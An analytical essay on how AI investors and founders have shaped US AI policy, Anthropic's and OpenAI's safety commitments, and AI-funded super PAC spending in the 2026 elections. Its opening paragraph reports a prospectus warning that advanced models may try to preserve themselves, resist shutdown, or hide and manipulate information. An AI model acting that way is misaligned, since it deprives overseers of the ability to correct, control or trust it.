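Companies use a prospectus to warn buyers about what might go wrong, partly so that shareholders can't later claim the company misled them. Anthropic's warnings are unusual. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in the version published on 26 October, mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to 24 Chasa, it also warns that advanced models may in some conditions try to preserve themselves, resist being shut down, or hide and manipulate information.

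Anthropic also warns that its caution may lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. NDTV Profit adds that the company might delay or abandon opportunities. Shareholders who bought after reading this warning would struggle to win a lawsuit over a delayed model, which gives Anthropic more room to be careful.

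But the prospectus also commits Anthropic to a business that depends on speed. Mowshowitz describes the core plan as "closing the loop" on self-improvement, and says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. He finds that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic presents pacing as something the whole industry must do together, except for admitting outside evaluators.

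Anthropic was writing for investors and for its lawyers, so the emphasis is weak evidence of what its leaders believe and better evidence of what they thought investors wanted to hear. They evidently expected investors to prefer a company that sounded normal and intended to keep up with its competitors.

### A dropped promise and a delayed model

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for matching its safeguards to its models' abilities. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes a statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' abilities outpace the safeguards. The essay also reports that employees told a longtime critic of the company, more than a dozen times, that the policy tied Anthropic to a mast, as Ulysses' crew tied him so that he couldn't steer toward the sirens.

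Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. It said that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that one-sided commitments no longer made sense with competitors racing ahead. Anthropic said it would instead publish regular risk reports and consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the danger of catastrophe was significant.

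Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month, but the promise had not kept investors away before then. Menlo, Lightspeed and Iconiq all made large investments while it was in force, and Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to more than $180 billion. This is evidence against blaming investors for the end of the promise.

They may not have taken it seriously, though, because a promise to pause doesn't hurt a company financially until the company has to keep it. By 2026 the models were much more capable, a pause had become a real possibility, and far more money was at stake. Anthropic's leaders might have dropped the promise because they expected investors to object, even if none did. They might equally have dropped it for the reason they gave, which is about rivals and would apply even to a company with no investors. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but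 it does show that the trust, which exists to protect this kind of commitment, didn't prevent the change.

Nine months later, and 11 days after the listing, Amodei revealed the training delay of at least six weeks, which no shareholder could have voted down. He attributed it to concerns about security and how the model would behave.

The delay is evidence that founders with enough votes and cash can choose to slow down. It also goes further than the prospectus suggested a month earlier, which supports Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic had understated how much it would give up for safety. But six weeks is short, and OpenAI had already paused work on its most capable models in September, so Anthropic was giving up less than it would have a year earlier. Investors may have welcomed the delay, since a stolen or uncontrollable model would hurt them too. Anthropic's share price rose on the day of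 the announcement, which fits that explanation, though other news could have moved it.

Anthropic kept the freedom to choose whether to stop in both decisions. In February it gave up a rule that could have forced it to stop, and in November it paused because its leaders thought that was wise. People who trust those leaders will see little to worry about, but the February change removed the one written promise that others could have held the company to.

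OpenAI's pause is a harder test, because OpenAI needs its investors more. Two months after it paused, it raised about half the minimum it had been seeking, at a lower valuation than it wanted. Investors may have been punishing it for the pause, but it might have raised just as little without one, because investors were losing enthusiasm for AI companies in general. In late October, according to 24 Chasa, some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion a week earlier, amid doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off.

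### Founders in control at Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI are racing even though their founders can ignore investors, which suggests that investor pressure is not the main reason companies race. Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of its shares. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Straits Times notes that SpaceX's listing concentrated power in him alone, while Anthropic's listing divides it among seven people. Zuckerberg and Musk have both spent tens of billions of dollars trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

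Musk has also shown how easily a founder can abandon a public purpose. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it.

In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give shareholders new non-voting stock, which would help Zuckerberg keep control if he later sold or gave away some of his shares. A shareholder sued within a week, but The Legal 500 expects the suit to fail because Meta's charter already gives Zuckerberg a majority of the votes.

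Meta's shareholders have sometimes been more cautious than the company. Activist investors spent years trying to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. A board that had to listen to those investors might have acted sooner, so insulating a founder from shareholders can remove pressure to be cautious as well as pressure to move faster.

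On 30 October 2025 Meta's shares fell about 11%, the day after it raised its forecast for spending on AI and reported a large tax charge. Many investors evidently thought Zuckerberg was spending too fast. Three months later Meta announced that it would spend between $115 billion and $135 billion in 2026, up from about $72 billion the year before, and its shareholders had no vote on the increase.

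## How AI investors have influenced US law and government

Investors who can't outvote a company's founder can still try to change the rules the company works under. Besides giving campaign money, AI investors have taken government positions, advised officials, hired lobbyists and paid for advocacy campaigns.

### David Sacks's two jobs

In December 2024 President-elect Trump chose Sacks as his adviser on AI and crypto and as head of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, according to McKenzie's (2024) *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'*. Sacks remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture firm he co-founded in 2017. He could keep that job because he joined the White House as a special government employee, a part-time status for outside experts. Such employees may work at most 130 days in any 12 months, according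 to a Reuters report by Bose.

Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own investments unless the government grants a waiver. Sacks received one for crypto in March 2025 and one for AI in June. The crypto waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. These are decisions about a whole industry rather than a single company. Even with this limit, the waiver may cover the decisions that most benefit a venture capitalist with stakes in hundreds of startups.

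Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Weiss's (2025) *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But in late 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held, 449 of them in companies tied to AI, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest 'Hit Piece' a 'Willful Misunderstanding'*. His public filings don't give the value of those stakes or the dates of his sales, so outsiders can't work out whether the job made him richer.

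Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" in an NPR report, Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments and that serving had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. That approval is less reassuring because Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver. In a letter to the Times, Sacks's lawyers also denied that he had influenced government purchasing, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict*.

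Sacks could have gained from the investments he kept even if he lost money on those he sold. But a financial interest doesn't prove that his investments changed his advice, since he might have opposed AI rules just as strongly without owning any shares.

While Sacks was in office, the administration loosened President Biden's limits on selling AI chips to China. Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, benefited most. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy its H200 chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Huang had little need to persuade Sacks, who already favored such sales. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

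In September 2025 Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter asking Sacks whether he had worked more than the 130 days he was allowed as a special government employee. He left his post on 26 March 2026, saying that his allotted time had run out, and became co-chair of the science council. He said he would keep helping to advance Trump's AI policy, and he was still influential two months later.

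### Andreessen Horowitz in Washington

Sriram Krishnan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became a White House adviser on AI. Marc Andreessen has never held a full-time government post, but in December 2024 he said he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, to help guide staff hiring, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* reports that Trump named him to the science council in March 2026. The council, which Mark Zuckerberg also joined, can recommend policies but can't make rules.

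The firm's everyday access may matter more than the council seat. White House officials and senior Republican aides in Congress regularly call a16z before any other outsider when they consider a step that could affect technology companies' AI plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). They call Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist. The report relies on accounts from current and former aides.

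Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has spent little on federal lobbying compared with large technology companies. It disclosed $950,000 in 2023, $1.8 million in 2024 and $1.49 million in 2025 up to August, according to Alamalhodaei (2025), in *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*. The 2025 figure was slightly more than the NVCA, the venture industry's trade group, had spent. In the first three months of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million, about four times a16z's total for 2024, while Amazon spent $4.4 million, Google $2.9 million, Anthropic $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, as Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports.

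About a quarter of all federal lobbyists, more than 3,500 people, worked on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). With so much competition for officials' attention, $1.8 million in lobbying can't by itself explain why officials call a16z first. Shared views, former colleagues in office and campaign donations are more likely reasons.

Federal lobbying disclosures also don't include money spent on campaigns about state bills, or the American Innovators Network, an a16z-backed group that lobbies for preemption. They also omit some of the hospitality that companies offer. In 2026, a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin on an industry-funded trip and met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. Some of the aides worked for members who were drafting federal AI legislation, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded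 Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). Venture firms were not the main hosts.

### How to tell influence from agreement

An official who shares an investor's views may ask for the investor's advice and follow it without doing anything differently. Suppose an investor gets the outcome it wants in eight decisions out of ten. If officials already favored that outcome in seven of those eight, the investor changed their minds in only one of the three decisions where they leaned the other way.

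The best evidence of influence is an official changing position soon after investors intervene. Even then, something else may have caused the change, such as a court case, an election or pressure from another industry. It also helps to look at what happened when other powerful groups objected, because investors who win only when no such group opposes them don't dominate policy.

This test can miss earlier influence. If Andreessen helped choose officials who agreed with him, nobody would need to change their minds later. But Trump wanted fewer rules himself, so he might have chosen similar people without Andreessen's help.

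### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for catastrophic dangers before release. Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill and, Transformer reports, paid for a website that urged Californians to write to their assembly members. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

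The firm got the outcome it wanted when Newsom vetoed the bill, but its website had been trying to reach legislators, who passed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress. Newsom said the bill singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He signed California's milder law a year later, which suggests that he objected to this bill more than to regulation in general.

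Newsom had not promised to sign SB 1047, so his veto wasn't a change of position. The veto is weak evidence of venture investors' influence because so many others also opposed the bill.

### The moratorium that lost 99–1

The next attempt was much more ambitious. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. Andreessen Horowitz and several large technology companies supported the idea. The moratorium would have freed AI companies from most state rules without requiring Congress to write any federal rules in return.

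The House passed the bill with the moratorium, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Republican governors, state attorneys general and children's safety groups had objected to it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, but then withdrew her support.

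The vote count makes the moratorium look less popular than it was, because senators who had backed it, including Cruz, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. Still, investors did not control Congress, since they could not get the moratorium passed even when Republicans held both chambers and the White House, where Sacks was working.

### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Trump then tried to do part of this without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of a federal broadband fund.

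Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Google had lobbied for the measure for months, and Sacks helped to shape it. According to Michigan Public's NPR report, the White House had shelved the idea the first few times he pressed for it. This looks more like influence than the SB 1047 veto does, since Sacks kept pressing until the White House agreed. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, went to Mar-a-Lago to lobby against Sacks's policies but failed. Trump also had his own reasons to sign, because he disliked regulation and the Senate had just blocked the legislative route.

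The order helped investors less than it might seem. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. The administration has had to rely on lawsuits, threats to withhold funding, and persuasion.

White House persuasion seems to have helped stop an AI safety bill in Utah. The state's House was considering the bill, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it, but it died in the Senate. Republican voters evidently didn't hold the bill against its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia,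 who unseated a state senator in June with 69.5% of the primary vote.

The evidence from Colorado is less clear. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hurried the legislators, but Polis had been asking for changes since he signed the original. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law despite the order and a veto request from CCIA, a technology trade group.

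OpenAI had lobbied for the December order, but by May 2026 it was seeking state regulations. Semafor reported that the White House had given it permission to do so. A company may prefer a state law it helped write to no law at all, but a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, may not share that preference.

### Two orders in the early summer of 2026

The clearest case of influence came in May 2026, after Sacks had left his post. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown such skill at hacking that officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order on testing. Under the order, companies could have voluntarily given national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the plan.

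According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks attended official briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. He then called Trump and warned that the voluntary tests would work like a licensing system, and that a later president could easily make them compulsory. Musk and Zuckerberg also called Trump. He canceled the ceremony on 21 May, when some of the executives he had invited were already on their way to Washington.

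According to a source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), the main reason was instead that Trump "just hates regulation". People in the industry had also asked why the Treasury would take a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws. Semafor's sources credited the callers, who they said had found allies on the National Economic Council and among Vice President JD Vance's staff.

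Officials had already settled the text and the date, and a few phone calls are the main known change in the last few hours. Trump's dislike of regulation helps explain why those calls were enough, but it can't explain the timing, because he disliked regulation just as much when he agreed to the ceremony.

But only one of the three callers was a venture capitalist. Musk and Zuckerberg run AI companies that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, and had their own reasons to dislike a plan those companies supported. The episode is good evidence that a few rich men could reach the president and change his mind, but weaker evidence about the venture capital industry, part of which had invested in the two companies that wanted the order.

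The callers also won less than the headlines suggested. In the narrower order he signed on 2 June, Trump asked companies to give the government 30 days to review their models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). In effect, the delay shortened a voluntary review by 60 days. The new text also rules out using the order to create a mandatory licensing system. BGR, a lobbying firm that works for a16z, called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis featuring a managing director who used to be Vance's counsel.

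Ten days later the government imposed a license requirement anyway, but only on Anthropic. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed letter", an export-control notice that applies only to its recipient. Anthropic now needed a license before any foreigner, even one on its own staff, could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order led Anthropic to shut off both models. Officials had used export law to control transfers of sensitive technology, but never the use of an AI model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

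The government did not publish the letter. Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

The government took Anthropic's best products off the market for nearly three weeks, even though the company had some of the richest backers in the country. This is strong evidence that AI investors as a group do not control US policy.

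It is much weaker evidence against Sacks's influence in particular, since he defended the restrictions and has long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Kahn had reported in May that the White House was also stopping Anthropic from sharing Mythos with more companies, while paying less attention to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an almost equally capable model. Officials may have thought the small difference in ability mattered, or they may have disliked Anthropic. Either way, the administration was treating the two companies' investors very differently.

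### Congress, preemption and the power to block models

By 2026 investors wanted Congress to override state rules on building AI models without giving federal officials the power to hold a model back. The White House agreed, and on 20 March it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Sacks promised to help get it passed.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have overridden state laws on how companies build models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the draft would override a Californian law on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI-made content. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42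 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the three-year override. They expected the industry to use the override in court to challenge state laws in general.

The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Investors had been trying to prevent this kind of power, but it was part of the same package that offered them preemption.

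In the Senate, the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a similar exchange with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their talks concerned a bill that would give AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The bill would let the government block some unsafe models, but it would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on children's safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

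Trump made a new law less likely on 14 September by saying that existing powers were enough, which suggested he wouldn't sign one. He also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

In November Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption". This means federal law would replace only state laws that protect people less than it does. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require audits and disclosures when companies use AI to improve AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

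Each proposal in the series has overridden less state law than the one before.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the tax and spending bill | Most AI laws, for ten years |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws on how companies build models, for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
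| November 2026 | Trahan's rewrite | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

Investors have therefore lost ground on preemption. They have done better on the power to block models, which Congress had still not created by early December. But investors may not be the reason, since Congress is slow and Trump's veto threat would have discouraged supporters anyway. His veto still matters after the election, because Democrats will be 11 senators short of the number needed to override it.

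In all these fights, investors did best when one person could decide, usually in private. Newsom vetoed a bill that the California legislature passed, and Trump signed an order on state laws after the Senate voted down a moratorium. More opponents get a vote in a legislature. These are only a few cases, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic shows that a single official can also act against investors without warning.

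### Two charges of regulatory capture

Critics of a16z and Sacks say that venture investors have captured the government to avoid rules. Sacks says that Anthropic and other large companies want to capture it through licenses that newcomers can't get. Both charges could be true, since different companies can influence the same officials for different purposes.

The charge against investors would be true if officials gave up a rule at investors' request while still believing it would protect the public. Something close to this happened in May 2026, when Trump dropped a text his own agencies had negotiated. To prove the charge, critics would need records showing that officials still thought the longer review was worth having, and that Trump gave in to the callers without being convinced. Evidence that Sacks's remaining investments gained from the change would strengthen the case, but that is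 hard to check because values are missing from his filings.

The charge against large companies is mostly a prediction, because Congress hasn't passed a licensing law. If it did, evidence for the charge would be faster approvals for established companies than for new ones, testers who depended on the established companies for work, and lobbying to extend the most expensive duties to smaller rivals.

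The FRONTIER Act doesn't fit this picture well, although OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of it. Its heaviest duty, paying a licensed outside organization for continuous assessment, applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter. A startup would be far below both limits. The newsletter presents a shortage of assessors as the bigger concern. If only three organizations qualified and each took nine months, a growing company that had just crossed the limits could run out of money while it waited. Under the bill, Congress's auditors would check every year whether there are enough assessors, but this would help only if somebody acted on the findings.

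Anthropic's draft bill fits even less well, because it would create a weak regulator, and a company that wanted a powerful agency to keep its rivals out would be unlikely to propose one. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and nobody else in government could suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Those terms would apparently have ruled out a letter like the one Lutnick had sent Anthropic a few months earlier. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. On these two points, Anthropic was asking for much the same as a16z, which wanted fewer state rules and limited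 federal power to block models.

The charge against investors is easier to investigate now because it concerns past events. Incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to look into ties between the White House and the technology industry. They could subpoena drafts of the May order and the messages officials exchanged on the day Trump refused to sign it.

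## What AI investors' spending on the 2026 elections achieved

While Congress debated preemption, AI investors spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. They usually buy ads for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign.

### Leading the Future and its model in crypto

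Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and other technology investors launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025 to elect candidates who favor preemption and light federal rules. Two strategists run it, the Republican Zac Moffatt and the former Democratic aide Josh Vlasto. The main committee passes most of its money to two affiliates: Think Big, which handles Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which handles Republicans. Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker, also lists a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

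Four people gave nearly all of the main committee's money. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). These gifts total $75 million. The committee received just under $76 million in all up to 14 October, according to *Democratic primacy of 2028* (Libnanews, 2026).

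The founders copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races, helping friendly candidates of both parties and attacking a few critics. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a progressive running for the Senate in California, and $40 million to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. CoinGeek's *‘Crypto voters’ don’t exist, deep-pocketed campaigners do* quotes a person familiar with Fairshake, who told the New Yorker that its backers cared little about Porter and wanted to "terrify other politicians". Vlasto has worked for both super PACs, and Andreessen and Horowitz are among the biggest donors to both.

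Many of Leading the Future's ads don't mention AI, just as Fairshake's didn't mention crypto. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that the group's first ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, praised him as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned investment in American technology but not AI. Later ads promised that Gober would lower everyday costs. In New York, Think Big attacked Alex Bores, a Democrat who had co-written a state AI safety law, for having worked at Palantir, a software company that serves the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores says he left because of Palantir's work for the agency. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, donated to Leading the Future.

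These ads may well be effective, but they make the results harder to interpret, because a win after a campaign about immigration and grocery prices doesn't show that voters want light rules for AI.

### Where Andreessen Horowitz's $115 million went

In May 2026 the New York Times calculated that a16z had given more than $115.5 million in the election cycle, making it the biggest donor of the midterms up to then, as Engadget reported. Less than half of that was for AI.

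| Recipient | Amount | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50 million | AI |
| Fairshake | $47.5 million | Crypto |
| MAGA Inc. | $12 million | President Trump's super PAC |
| Republican National Committee | $0.9 million | The Republican Party |
| Others | about $5 million | Various |

The figure for Leading the Future comes from election filings, and the last line is what remains after subtracting the other four. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the founders' total at $116 million just after the election, so the founders apparently gave little after the spring.

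Counting the whole sum as AI money therefore more than doubles the real figure. But the gifts to Trump's super PAC may also have helped the firm get its views on AI heard, and nobody can separate the part of those gifts that went toward AI from the rest.

### A rival network with Anthropic's money

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Carson says Leading the Future forced them to act. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks investors created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws.

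Public First has one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and a third that gives to the other two. The nonprofit above them, Public First Action, can keep its donors secret. Anthropic has disclosed giving it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. The two gifts made up half of the $80 million the nonprofit had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

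*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. This condition matters less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for staff and policy campaigns and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. So both networks ran largely on money from the AI industry. Venture capital helped fund both sides, since Anthropic got much of its cash from firms such as Menlo and Lightspeed, although those firms didn't choose its political donations.

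### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of the two networks' money range from under $80 million to more than $200 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $140 million | Money that Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised |
| $76 million | Receipts of Leading the Future's main committee up to 14 October |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending, in Bloomberg's count |
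| More than $63 million | Public First's spending, in its own count |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |

Leading the Future announced $125 million for 2025, but its filings with election officials for that year showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Pledges that donors hadn't yet paid and gifts to the nonprofit arm could explain the gap. Announcing a large sum also helps the group if it wants to frighten politicians.

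Transfers between committees can also cause money to be counted twice. By mid-October the main committee had paid out $52 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees. If it gives Think Big $10 million and Think Big spends $8 million of that on ads, adding the spending in their two reports gives $18 million, even though only $10 million existed and only $8 million of it was spent on reaching voters.

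The two networks' own totals add up to at least $117 million, more than the $79 million spent on races for Congress. Those totals evidently include other work, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. For comparison, Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections.

### The contest over Alex Bores

Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-sponsored a law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was likely to take the seat (WYSU, 2026).

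Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other groups that favor AI regulation brought the total on his side to $19 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). On 23 June Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote.

Bores, the candidate the investors had singled out, lost, but their money may not have been the reason. Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Calvin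 credits the backlash against the attacks. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, had already called the attention a boost for Bores seven months before the vote. But the $19 million spent in support of Bores could also explain much of his rise, and Calvin has an interest in persuading politicians that attacks backfire.

Investors gained very little on policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night he said he wouldn't take his cues from either group of companies, and he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. But Bores's defeat meant Congress missed out on a member who already knew how to write an AI law.

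Leading the Future also lost a large donation because of the attack. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI's employees strongly objected, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The $25 million was about three times what the group had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. The same month, Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

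### South Carolina and the national results

Among competitive races in November, the AI super PACs spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million to help her, or $4.1 million by Bloomberg's count. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

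In Bloomberg's first count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported had won, compared with 10 of the 17 that Public First supported. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. In one of them, the Democrat Scott Colom later defeated Mississippi Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith, a Republican whom Leading the Future had supported, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). Leading the Future's final count can therefore be at most 42 of 48.

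Public First's winners include two state legislators who wrote major AI legislation: Scott Wiener of California (SB 1047) and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Several Republicans it supported lost.

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future won at least 85% of its races and Public First won 59%, but this doesn't mean that Leading the Future used its money better. A group can have an excellent record without changing any results, by backing likely winners. For example, a group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance should expect about 43 wins out of 48, or 90%, even if its ads make no difference.

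Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats in November. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of Leading the Future's riskier picks lost. Besides the $4.8 million for Graham, American Mission spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. In 2024 Fairshake had spent $2.3 million to elect Buckhout's opponent, so a16z has helped pay for campaigning both for and against Buckhout.

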